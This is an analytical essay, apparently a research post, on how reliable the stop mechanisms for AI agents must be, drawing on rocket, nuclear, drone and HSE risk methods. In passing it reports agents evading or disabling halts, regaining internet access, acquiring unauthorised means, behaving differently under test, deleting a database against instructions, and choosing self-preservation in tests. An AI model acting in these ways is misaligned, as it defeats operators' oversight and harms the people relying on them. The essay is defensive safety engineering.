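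A system that keeps changing also needs to be tested after changes, not only on a schedule. Under the 2025 draft, launch operators would run an end-to-end test of the flight safety system no more than 14 days before the planned launch. They would repeat it if anything might since have affected the system, such as a lightning strike or someone unplugging a connector. Stop paths for AI agents often break for similarly ordinary reasons, such as an expired certificate or a renamed account. The operator should therefore repeat the scheduled test after every change to the agent's tools or permissions.

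The formula assumes that faults and emergencies happen independently, so it fails if the agent causes the fault. An agent could disable the stop path after it passes the morning's test and begin doing harm a minute later. More frequent testing would hardly reduce that risk. The operator would have to keep the agent from reaching the stop mechanism at all.

### Keeping a drone inside its limits

Drone regulators focus more on where the machine can go. National aviation authorities have developed a shared method for assessing drone flights, called SORA, through a group called JARUS. Under SORA, the operator defines a volume of airspace for the flight and a buffer on the ground around it. If the drone leaves the volume, the operator must end the flight at once, and the buffer must be large enough for the drone to come down inside it.

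For flights next to crowds and other sensitive areas, the 2019 version of SORA limited a drone to leaving its volume less than once in 10,000 flight hours. It also required that no single failure could carry the drone beyond the buffer. Version 2.5, published in 2024, has three levels of containment. The required level depends partly on the drone's size and on how many people are in the neighbouring area. That area extends as far as the drone could fly in three minutes at top speed, with a minimum of 5 kilometres and a maximum of 35.

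The same drone may therefore need stronger containment beside a stadium than over farmland. By the same logic, an AI agent in a sandbox connected to a hospital's live systems needs stronger containment than one on an isolated computer. The ban on single failures would also have ruled out the arrangement OpenAI had in July 2026, in which one flaw in a shared service was enough to reconnect the agents to the internet.

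Distance gives little protection against an online agent, because it can reach almost any connected computer within three minutes. The operator can instead delay the effects of the agent's actions. If a bank holds an agent's payments for ten minutes, a halt that takes five minutes can still stop payments the agent has already ordered.

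## How could a figure for an AI agent be derived?

The FAA's rocket rules and IEC 61508 both start from a harm and work back to how reliable the safeguard has to be. An operator can do the same for an AI agent. The calculation needs the frequency of harm the operator will tolerate, the number of times the agent needs halting, and the chance that a failed halt causes the harm.

### Working back from the harm

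Suppose an agent creates D demands a year, its halt fails in a fraction p of them, and a fraction c of those failures ends in serious harm. Serious harm then happens D × p × c times a year on average. If the operator will tolerate it no more than F times a year, the probability of failure on demand has to satisfy

p ≤ F ÷ (D × c).

Take an operator who accepts one serious event in 10,000 years. The agent needs halting 20 times a year, and 1 percent of failed halts cause serious harm. With no halt at all, there would be 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 serious events a year, or one every five years. The tolerable rate is 0.0001 a year, so the allowed probability of failure is

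0.0001 ÷ 0.2 = 0.0005,

or 1 demand out of 2,000. Dividing the tolerable rate by the demand rate alone, as the NRC staff did for scrams in 1978, would give 1 in 200,000, because it treats every failed halt as a serious event.

The formula covers only the harm that follows a failed halt. An agent can also do damage in the minutes before a successful halt takes effect, so the risk budget needs a separate share for that damage.

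Averages can hide most of the risk. Suppose that in 19 of the 20 demands the agent is only stuck, so a failed halt does no serious harm. In the twentieth it is actively evading control, and 1 failed halt in 5 causes serious harm. The average chance that a failed halt causes serious harm is still 1 percent. Suppose also that the halt always works on the stuck agent but fails 1 time in 100 against the evasive one, so its average failure rate is the permitted 1 in 2,000. Serious harm then happens 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002 times a year, or once in 500 years. That is 20 times as often as the operator meant to allow, because the halt fails only where failure matters most. To avoid this mistake, the operator has to calculate D × p × c separately for each kind of demand and add the results.

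### Grades of lost control

Setting a frequency for "serious harm" requires specifying how serious the harm is. In a playbook from the research group Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) divide losses of control over AI into three grades. A deviation does limited harm and is easy to contain. Their examples are a coding agent that deleted a live database despite instructions not to change anything, and an OpenAI agent that made a purchase when the user had only asked it to find the cheapest option. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is hard, but possible, to contain. Strict loss of control is total and permanent, as in human extinction.

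The boundary between a deviation and a bounded loss is $1.4 billion. Stix and colleagues adapted it from a 2011 US government assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national event if it cost at least $1 billion, by adjusting that figure for inflation. They also searched 130 works for scenarios and found 12 concrete enough to price. Eight were bounded and four strict. The cheapest cost about $30 billion, so almost any boundary below that would fit the evidence. They offer their boundaries as a guide to intuition rather than exact values.

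The grades depend on severity and on persistence, or how hard it is to stop the AI system and the harmful process it has begun. Persistence therefore depends largely on whether a halt works. An operator should grade the harm as if the halt had failed, as the FAA does for rockets.

The deviation grade is too broad for most firms because it covers both an unwanted purchase and a loss of $1 billion. The examples below split it at $1 million.

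### Three deployments

All the inputs in this example are invented. A coding assistant works in a sandbox with no internet access and daily backups. It needs halting 50 times a year, but failing to halt it rarely costs much. A second agent has production credentials, meaning passwords to a company's live systems, and needs halting 20 times a year. A large fleet of agents doing AI research inside a laboratory needs halting 1,000 times a year in total. Each operator tolerates a loss of more than $1 million once in 100 years and a bounded loss of control once in a million years.

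| Deployment | Harm | Demands a year | Share of failed halts that cause the harm | Allowed failures per demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding assistant in a sandbox | Over $1 million | 50 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5 |
| Agent with production credentials | Over $1 million | 20 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 200 |
| Agent with production credentials | Bounded loss of control | 20 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Research fleet | Over $1 million | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
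| Research fleet | Bounded loss of control | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

A halt has to meet the strictest figure for its deployment. A crude halt is enough for the sandboxed assistant. For the agent with production credentials, the halt's probability of failure can be at most half the limit for safety integrity level 3. For the fleet, it can be at most a tenth of the limit for level 4, which is about a third of the NRC's 1983 estimate for a reactor scram. An operator who needs a halt that reliable should probably change the deployment instead of trying to build one.

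The fleet's figure may still be too lenient. Suppose that once a year the laboratory discovers a shared flaw and has to stop every agent at once, and that 1 in 10 failures of this fleet-wide halt leads to a bounded loss. That single demand adds as much risk as the other thousand together. If both kinds of halt are equally reliable, each may fail no more than 1 time in 200,000.

### The least certain number

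A tenfold error in any input changes the answer tenfold, but some inputs are likely to have larger errors than others. The operator can count demands, and after a year or so should know their rate to within a factor of two or three. For ordinary losses, it can also learn a good deal about c by listing what the agent can reach and testing that backups restore. The change in c accounts for most of the difference between the first two rows of the table, since c rises a hundredfold while the demand rate falls by more than half.

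For a bounded loss, c is a guess. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) names the lack of historical data as an obstacle to estimating the risk of losing control. If the true value of c for the agent with production credentials lies anywhere between 1 in 100 and 1 in a million, the acceptable probability that its halt fails lies between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 20.

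The tolerable frequency, F, varies even more. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) report in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that the accepted frequency of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year across industries and countries. For the same agent, that range gives allowed probabilities from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 200 million. The allowed probability for the gravest harms therefore depends mainly on F, which is chosen rather than measured.

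### When the harm has no upper limit

Suppose the operator of the agent with production credentials wants losses ten times as large to be ten times as rare. If a failed halt is also ten times less likely to cause the larger loss, a failure rate of 1 in 200 is acceptable at every size of loss. If it is only three times less likely, the acceptable failure rate falls by a factor of 3.3 with each tenfold increase in loss. It reaches about 1 in 7,400 for a loss of $1 billion and about 1 in 7 million for a loss of $550 trillion, the most expensive scenario in the Apollo playbook. In this second case, if losses had no maximum, no failure probability above zero would be low enough. Nobody knows how much less likely a failed halt of an AI agent is to cause larger losses than smaller ones.

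Strict loss of control can happen only once, so a yearly frequency is an odd measure for it. If 1,000 operators each allow a 1 in a million chance of it per year, the total chance is about 1 in 1,000 a year, or nearly 10 percent over a century. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), a guide from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, says that society finds some consequences too extreme to accept, however unlikely.

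The better response is to limit the harm an agent can cause. Stix and colleagues recommend giving an agent only the tools and permissions its task requires, and forgoing some high-stakes deployments. If an agent has no means of causing the worst outcomes, the operator doesn't have to rely on halting it to prevent them. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because an agent may acquire means that nobody gave it, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

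### Borrowing a ceiling from another industry

According to Koessler and colleagues, most regulators seem to have chosen their limits by copying other industries or countries. That may explain why so many of them limit an individual's risk of death to 1 in a million a year. If they did copy, their agreement is weaker evidence for that figure than if each had reached it independently.

Limits for accidents that kill many people vary widely, which leaves little consensus on which to base a figure for AI agents. Koessler and colleagues cite a British limit for transporting dangerous substances that allows a 1 in a million yearly chance of killing 1,000 people. A Swiss limit for tunnels and fixed installations rejects even a 1 in a billion chance. Limits can also differ for the same technology. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, found that France's limit on reactor failure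 is ten times stricter than that of the United States.

Some of this variation is deliberate. HSE said in its document on nuclear risk that it didn't apply precisely the same limits everywhere, because people arguably tolerate some hazards more readily than others. Limits also vary with what is at stake. For the most leniently treated kind of failure, the US building standard allows a storage shed to fail about once in 8,000 years and a hospital about once in 200,000, according to *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*. The same compilation warns against regulation that demands "fake low probabilities", and a very strict ceiling for AI agents could easily do the same.

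The advantage of borrowing a ceiling from another industry is that people with no stake in the agent chose it before anyone estimated the agent's risk. But the available ceilings span five orders of magnitude, so an operator can probably find one that its halt already meets. The operator should therefore explain how the industry it borrowed from resembles its own deployment, both in the harm involved and in who would suffer it.

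### Unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable

HSE uses two limits. Above the upper limit, it treats a risk as unacceptable whatever the benefits, with rare exceptions. Below the lower limit, a risk is broadly acceptable and usually needs no further action. In between, people tolerate a risk in return for a benefit, provided the risk is properly assessed, periodically reviewed and kept "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). This means reducing the risk until the cost of any further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

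The upper limit on the risk of death is 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. The lower limit is 1 in a million a year for both. HSE also considers an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if it is more likely than 1 in 5,000 a year. That figure comes from Canvey Island, an industrial site on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements.

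If an agent at a chemical plant needed halting 20 times a year, and 1 failed halt in 100 would kill 50 people, a halt that failed 1 time in 1,000 would put the plant exactly at HSE's limit of a 1 in 5,000 chance of such an accident each year. HSE intends this limit only for major industrial installations and warns that it may not suit very different risks, such as a burst dam. It would suit a fleet of research agents even less.

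This scheme differs from a simple ceiling in the middle region. Suppose the halt for the agent with production credentials fails 1 time in 200, so the firm has one large loss in 100 years, at an average cost of $5 million. The expected cost is $50,000 a year. A better halt that fails 1 time in 2,000 would save $45,000 a year but cost $100,000 a year. On an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits, the firm would reject it. But if "grossly disproportionate" means a cost of more than three times the benefit, a multiple picked here only for illustration, the firm has to buy it.

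Koessler and colleagues note that critics find ALARP vague and blame it for excessive caution and stifled innovation. For halting an AI agent, vagueness seems the greater danger, because the operator is the first to judge what is practicable. HSE defends ALARP by arguing that simpler rules do worse. Fixed limits can lead analysts to assume unrealistic worst cases, while pure cost-benefit analysis sets no upper bound on risk. A rule requiring the best available technology could force furniture makers to keep their factories as clean as those that make medicines.

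HSE admits that its upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999–2000, about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died at work, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. Gas in the home killed about 1 person in 1.5 million a year, below even the lower limit, but HSE still acted because some landlords were endangering tenants by skipping cheap safety checks. The scheme works mainly through the duty to keep reducing risk and through attention to who imposes the risk on whom. In June 2025 HSE said that it did not intend to change the principles, although it was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors.

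### No worse than what came before

European transport regulation includes a principle that a new system should add no more risk than the best existing one. An operator could likewise require an agent to be no riskier than the employee or program it replaces. People already live with that risk, so the requirement seems modest.

An agent held to a human's failure rate can still cause more losses, depending on the unit of exposure. If a bookkeeper and an agent each cause one serious loss per million payments, but the agent handles a hundred times as many payments, it causes a hundred times as many losses. Copies of one model might also all make the same mistake on the same day, which bookkeepers rarely do.

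A moving baseline can also hide rising risk. Ziosi and colleagues found that AI developers variously compare new models with human performance, their own previous model or competitors' models. If each release is 10 percent riskier than the last, a difference too small for most tests to detect, 20 releases in a row can pass while the risk grows almost sevenfold. Koessler and colleagues worry that each company could also justify reckless behaviour by expecting its rivals to be reckless.

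An operator can stop this drift by fixing the baseline at a particular date and limiting the total risk as well as the rate. Even then, the comparison works only for harms that the old arrangement could also cause. No bookkeeper could cause a strict loss of control, so there is no baseline for that grade.

### Costs, benefits and alternatives

Cost-benefit analysis lets an operator accept more risk from a more valuable agent. Koessler and colleagues found that few regulators choose their limits this way. The main exception is shipping. Its regulators divided airlines' revenue, as a measure of aviation's benefit, by the number of deaths aviation causes, and applied the ratio to ships.

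Koessler and colleagues point out that revenue would be a poor measure of AI's benefits because it may not reflect gains such as fundamental scientific advances. Ziosi and colleagues add that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to cases where uncertainty is high or harms are hard to price. If very large losses are possible, the result will depend almost entirely on a guess about the worst case. Cost-benefit analysis is reasonable for deviations in which a firm mainly risks its own money, but much weaker when third parties bear the loss.

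The decision researcher Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues doubted that anyone could find a universally acceptable level of risk. In *Acceptable Risk* (1981), they argued that people accept options rather than risks. Each option has its own benefits and drawbacks, so the best one need not carry the least risk. A manager might accept a halt that fails 1 time in 200 if the only alternative is to do without the agent, but reject the same halt after learning that the agent could work on a copy of the database.

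Taken alone, this view would leave a regulator with no number to enforce, and an operator could make almost any risk look good by comparing it with a bad enough alternative. An upper limit solves that problem. Below the limit, Fischhoff's approach is probably the most useful, because it draws attention to inputs that the formula takes as given. If restricting what the agent can delete makes a failed halt ten times less likely to cause a large loss, the acceptable failure rate for the halt rises from 1 in 200 to 1 in 20. Such a restriction will often be cheaper than making the halt ten times more reliable.

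### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Most AI developers have avoided choosing a tolerable frequency. They use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. A risk threshold instead states how likely a harm of a given size is allowed to be.

Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds better in principle, because they concern the harm itself and allow a company to treat different dangers consistently. Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But a company can still lower its estimate to fit the limit, and estimates of AI risk are unreliable even when nobody distorts them. Capability tests are far less uncertain. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and base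 decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

The formula can link capability thresholds to the required reliability of the halt. The sandboxed coding assistant's halt is allowed to fail 1 time in 5 because only 1 failed halt in 1,000 leads to a large loss. If tests show that a new model can find and use passwords nobody gave it, that share might rise to 1 in 10, and the halt would then be allowed to fail only 1 time in 500. The ability to exploit such passwords thus becomes a capability threshold, and the operator has to improve the halt before deploying a model that crosses it.

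Koessler and colleagues suggest breaking a risk into several events and having a different assessor estimate each one, to make distorted estimates less likely. An operator could have one team estimate the demand rate and another estimate the harm from failed halts, without telling either team what answer the company needs.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the published safety policies of 12 AI developers with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. None of the developers expressed the risk it would accept as a combination of severity and probability. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but set no limit on its probability. xAI gave a threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage for misuse, but none for loss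 of control. Google DeepMind described its thresholds for misalignment, in which a model pursues unintended goals, as exploratory and gave no acceptance criteria for them.

Because F is missing, an outsider can't use the formula to work out how often any of these developers would let a halt fail. The review covered only written commitments, and a company may do more than its policy promises, or less. SaferAI, the reviewers' organisation, helped write one of the 12 policies, that of the technology company G42.

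Ziosi and colleagues found in April 2026 that developers still relied mainly on capability thresholds and often left out the safety margins that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires. The margin should allow for errors in the assessment and for safeguards that turn out weaker than expected. If an operator calculates that the acceptable probability of a failed halt is 1 in 2,000, but suspects that its estimate of c is ten times too low, it should aim for 1 in 20,000.

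### Where needless stops are cheap

How readily an operator can halt an agent depends on how much is lost if the halt proves unnecessary. In *One “9” of uptime reliability for dangerously powerful AIs might suffice*, Greenblatt argues that little is lost in many of the most dangerous uses. AI companies try to keep their models available more than 99.9 percent of the time, which allows less than nine hours of downtime a year. If investigating an alarm takes six hours, there is time for only one false alarm a year. Greenblatt thinks that AI research, and safety research in particular, could tolerate about 10 percent downtime, enough for 146 false alarms a year. Even if research agents were shut down on a random day every week, they would lose only about a seventh of their output.

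With that much slack, an operator can set its monitors to raise an alarm at weaker signs of trouble and pause the agents whenever conditions are unfamiliar. It can also run regular shutdown drills, which show whether the procedure works and whether anything important has come to depend on the agents unnoticed. Stopping early leaves time to try again if the first attempt fails, as it did at Browns Ferry, and so reduces the chance that the failure leads to harm. This helps the research fleet, which had by far the strictest requirement of the three deployments.

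The argument doesn't extend to every agent. A commenter on Greenblatt's post points out that everyday tools should probably be available 99.99 percent of the time or more, because even a short outage can block a lot of useful work. If a hospital or a power grid depends on an agent, a needless stop can be dangerous. Some companies may also resist the idea for research, since a laboratory racing its competitors will be reluctant to give up a tenth of its output.

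Staff may also start to dismiss alarms if too many are false. An operator can guard against this by having each alarm automatically pause the agents until a person approves a restart. If an engineer ignores an alarm, the downtime lasts longer, but a dangerous agent isn't left running.

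## How small a probability can testing support?

The previous section's example allowed the halt for an agent with production credentials to fail 1 time in 2,000. Showing by testing alone that a halt meets this requirement takes about 6,000 drills in a row without a failure.

### Three divided by the number of drills

Suppose a halt fails with probability p on each demand, and the operator runs n independent drills. The chance that every drill succeeds is (1 − p)^n. A clean record is therefore possible even with a bad halt, but it becomes less likely as p grows. The upper confidence bound is the largest p that would still produce a clean record at least 5 percent of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

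p ≈ 3 ÷ n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − p is about −p when p is small. With 300 faultless drills the bound is 1 in 100, which is where the bookkeeping firm's figure came from.

| Reliability | Failures allowed | Drills needed if none fails | Drills needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.900 | 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |
| 0.99 | 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 0.999 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | About 4,740 |
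| 0.999999 | 1 in a million | About 3 million | About 4.7 million |

If one of the firm's 300 drills fails, its bound rises from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent. A total of 473 drills with one failure would bring the bound back to 1 percent, but only if the firm chose that number at the start. If it instead plans 299 drills and adds another 174 only when exactly one fails, a halt that fails 1 time in 100 has a 7.6 percent chance of passing, rather than the 5 percent the firm believes.

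The 95 percent confidence level, which means the same here as in the FAA's rocket rules, is not a 95 percent chance that the probability of failing to halt is below the bound. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, explain that such a chance also depends on what the assessor believed about the software before testing it.

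### When 300 drills are worth 30

The bound assumes that drills resemble real emergencies, that drill outcomes are independent and that the system stays the same. All three assumptions are doubtful for AI agents.

Even for ordinary software, test conditions may not resemble real use closely enough to predict reliability. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knows how to use test results from one environment to predict reliability in a different one. Language models can be sensitive to wording alone. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated how often Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, would give a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobia.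 The chance was about 1 in a million for the original question and 19 percent for the worst of 25 paraphrases, none of them written to trick the model. A firm that always words the stop instruction the same way in tests therefore learns little about how the model would respond to other wordings. The model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in real use.

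Dependence between drills can be just as damaging. Salako and Zhao use a model in which one failure makes another more likely. Suppose a halt fails on 1 percent of demands overall, but its failures come in runs of ten on average, perhaps because each run has a single lasting cause. The chance of getting through 300 drills without a failure is then about 73 percent, compared with 5 percent if failures were independent. The firm would need nearly 3,000 drills, rather than 300, to support its claim.

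Operators change agents constantly. A new tool lets the agent start kinds of processes that no earlier drill had to stop. A new system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) can change what the agent does in a familiar situation. Strictly speaking, each such change restarts the count of faultless full drills, just as a new model does. A firm that updates its model every month would need about 100 full drills a day to support a claimed failure probability of 1 in 1,000 for each version.

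Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for predicting the next result from a record of unbroken success. Someone who starts with no idea how often a process succeeds, and then sees n successes in n attempts, should put the chance of another success at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten harmless updates, that leaves a 1 in 12 chance that the next one damages the halt. Repairs need the same caution. Littlewood and Strigini observe that a bad fix can make software worse by any amount, and that the only way to gain confidence in a fix seems to be to run the software for a long time without seeing a failure from it.

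### The case against one in a billion

In 1993 two papers argued that nobody could show by testing that software met the most demanding safety targets. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs on average for 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before it fails. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would still wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

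Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined two shortcuts. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent after the first fix to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs alone would take about 340,000 years.

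The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and combine their outputs by vote. This relies on the versions failing independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this with 27 versions and a million inputs, and found far more joint failures than independence would produce. Butler and Finelli add that testing can't establish independence at the failure rates that matter, though it can refute it. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, although joint failures would be a thousand times more common than independence implies. An operator with two stop mechanisms for an agent has the same difficulty showing that they fail independently.

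Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking how long a program that has not yet failed should be expected to keep running. Someone who has watched a program run for 1,000 hours without failing, and knows nothing else about it, should give even odds that it will last another 1,000. Even odds on a billion hours would require a billion hours without failure. An assessor who needs a million hours but can test for only a thousand must in effect believe before testing that the program will last the million.

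Unlike flight software, the command link of a halt is seldom called on and quick to test. Butler and Finelli concede that testing can support very small probabilities for such systems, though they set them aside as outside their subject. If an automated test of the stop command takes a tenth of a second, 3 million tests take three and a half days. But 3 million complete drills of five minutes each would take 28 years, and staff who face a drill every five minutes won't react like staff surprised by an emergency twice a year.

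Cheap computing has since made very large simulated tests practical. In a follow-up article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept this but argue that other doubts then become the main limit, such as whether the test equipment is sound and the check on each result is correct. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a firm's test script records a success whenever the agent's main process ends, even if its subprocesses keep running. Running the script ten million more times would not reduce that 1 percent chance.

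The follow-up also clarifies that the 1993 paper set no fixed limit, although many people had cited it for one of about 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini consider a universal limit absurd, because a nuclear protection system may consist of a few lines of code while air traffic control involves vast interacting systems. The 1 in 10,000 figure does appear in their paper, as the lowest failure probability that British nuclear guidelines let anyone assume for safety-critical software. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues by contrast that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. These positions are compatible. Reliability figures are probably meaningful for the stop command, but probably not for a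 language model's willingness to be stopped.

### Adding what the operator already believes

Testing is rarely the only evidence. An operator may also know that the stop code is short, that experts have reviewed it and that similar code has worked for years. Bayesian statistics can combine such knowledge with test results, but it normally requires a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before testing begins. Hardly anyone can justify such a detailed prior, and one chosen for convenience can make the estimated probability of failure far lower than the evidence justifies.

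*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced a more cautious approach, now called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence justifies, such as 90 percent confidence that the failure rate is below some figure. The method then finds the most pessimistic result that any prior consistent with those beliefs would give.

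Take an operator who is 90 percent sure that a stop command fails no more than 1 time in 10,000, and can say nothing about the remaining 10 percent. Before any tests, the worst case is that the command always fails if the belief is wrong, so the chance of failure on the next demand is about 10 percent. Now suppose the command works in 300 tests. A command that always fails could not have produced that record. Using a formula from Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, the worst remaining prior puts the 90 percent at exactly 1 in 10,000 and the 10 percent at about 1 in 280. That second rate is bad enough to matter and good enough to have survived the tests. Weighting each rate by how well it explains the clean record gives

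(0.9 × 0.970 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.344 × 0.00355) ÷ (0.9 × 0.970 + 0.1 × 0.344) ≈ 0.00023,

or about 1 failure in 4,300 demands. The numbers 0.970 and 0.344 are the chances of 300 successes at each rate. An assessor who began by treating all failure rates as equally likely would get 1 in 302 from the same tests.

Most of that improvement comes from the prior belief. If the operator is only 50 percent sure, the result worsens to about 1 in 970. Ten times as many tests would improve the original figure only to 1 in 8,800, and no number of tests could take it below 1 in 10,000, because the worst case always assumes that the belief is only just true. The calculation also treats the tests as independent. Salako and Zhao allowed for doubt about independence when they applied a version of the calculation to a nuclear protection system, and concluded that assuming independence can make an assessment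 extremely optimistic.

The method suits the parts of a halt that people have designed and can inspect, but it is hard to see what could justify 90 percent confidence in a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 for the model itself.

### Estimating behaviour that nobody has seen

A language model's output is partly random, so a request that gets a safe answer once may get a dangerous one on the thousandth attempt. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. The model complied with 1.6 percent of the requests when they took only its most likely answer to each, but it complied at least once with 74 percent when they sampled 10,000 answers to each.

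Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small probabilities to predict larger ones. For each question in a test set, they measure the probability p that the model shows the unwanted behaviour and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). Extreme-value theory, the statistics of floods and other record events, suggests that among high scores, the logarithm of the share of questions above a given score falls in a straight line as that score rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it, so they can use a test of 1,000 questions to estimate the highest probability among 100,000.

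The forecasts were useful but rough. When Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to predict the worst of 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability in 86 percent of the tests on dangerous chemical and biological information. Across all sizes of test set, 72 percent of the forecasts were that close. Overall, 34 percent were too low, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical model.

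One of their experiments is closely related to halting. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different system prompts and asked it multiple-choice questions, some of which offered a way to avoid being taken offline. Using test sets in which no system prompt had led the model to choose power-seeking, self-preservation or copying itself elsewhere, they predicted what share of prompts would do so. The predictions were off by a factor of about 11 on average, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler forecasting model. But a multiple-choice answer may be a poor guide to what an agent does with real tools. The method also assumes that later questions come from the same source as the test questions, and the researchers checked it only up to about a thousand times the size of the test set. An operator using such a forecast in a risk budget should probably multiply it by at least ten.

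Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of rare answers more directly. They alter a model's internal activity so that it misbehaves often, collect its answers, and weight each one by how likely the unaltered model was to produce it. With 500 samples they can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, using 10 to 20 times fewer samples than they would need if they repeatedly sampled the unaltered model. The method needs access to the model's internals and relies on a second model to judge which answers are harmful. The researchers have tested it only on single replies from models that don't reason at length before answering, so it doesn't yet cover an agent working on a long task.

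Testing can support much smaller probabilities only in very small, simple settings. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) estimate the probability that a tiny model, with at most four layers, ranks one particular word fragment first. These probabilities range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion, and they estimate them by splitting each event into a series of less unlikely steps. They found that some earlier methods often estimate exactly zero for the rarest events, while another tends to estimate too high. For a risk budget, an estimate that is too high is much safer than an estimate of zero.

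### A fault tree for the halt

A fault tree combines the separate figures for the command, the staff and the model into one figure for the halt, starting from the failure and working backwards. A halt fails if any of its five links fails, so the tree joins the links with an "or" and adds their probabilities. By Boole's inequality, this sum never understates the total. Where a link has a backup, the link and its backup must both fail, so the tree joins them with an "and". The figures below are invented.

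| Link | Chance of failure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the problem | 1 in 50 | Planted faults |
| Someone decides in time | 1 in 20 | Expert guess |
| The command arrives | 1 in 10,000 | Automated tests |
| The agent and its subprocesses stop | 1 in 200 | Full drills |
| What they started reaches a safe state | 1 in 100 | Full drills |

The total is at most 8.5 percent, and more than half of it comes from the decision. Making the command ten times more reliable would barely change the total. An automatic pause that acts when nobody decides would cut it to about 3.8 percent, if the pause fails 1 time in 20 and independently of the decision. Fault trees are most useful for showing an operator where to spend money, which they can do even when the figures are rough.

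An event tree is a much weaker source of very small probabilities. Like the NRC's event tree for scrams, it leaves out whatever its designers overlooked, and the one above has no branch for an agent that interferes. If experts put the chance of interference anywhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10, the total probability of failure with the automatic pause lies between 3.8 and about 14 percent, and their guess affects that total more than all the drill results do.

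Touzet and colleagues recommend that experts train in calibration, make such guesses through a structured procedure, and state their uncertainty. They also criticise published estimates of AI risk for neglecting how one event's probability depends on another's. Their organisation, SaferAI, has tried the approach on cyberattacks, building nine models that break an attack into steps but still treat the steps as independent. Having nine security experts estimate the steps of one scenario took eight weeks and cost $10,000.

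In 2026 this work set off a debate over whether breaking a risk into steps improves the estimate. Its defenders argue that experts find narrow questions easier, and that a shared set of steps stops them from silently imagining different scenarios. A critic replied that experts who agree on every step but disagree about the total must disagree about the model, so using a single model chosen by the organisers hides the largest uncertainty. A fixed model can also miss effects that change the answer completely, such as a rush of new attackers once an attack proves profitable. The defenders conceded much of this and hope in future to ask experts to estimate the total as well as the individual steps. For loss of control, they are pursuing a more qualitative approach.

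The critic seems right about the total, and the problem is probably worse for halts, since security experts have a long record of past attacks to learn from. Asking for both kinds of estimate is still a useful check that takes little effort. If engineers' estimates for each link combine to a 4 percent chance of failure, but the same engineers would put the chance for the whole halt at 20 percent, the tree probably omits a way the halt can fail.

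### The smallest figure for each kind of evidence

These limits are approximate, and each assumes that the agent doesn't change while the evidence accumulates.

| Evidence | Smallest probability it supports | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Full drills with staff | 1 in 100 with 300 drills, 1 in 1,000 with 3,000 | The whole halt, if the agent behaves as it would in an emergency |
| Automated tests of the stop command | About 1 in a million, if the test script is sound | The command link |
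| Tests plus a partly justified belief | No smaller than the rate in the belief, 1 in 10,000 in the example | Parts that people can inspect |
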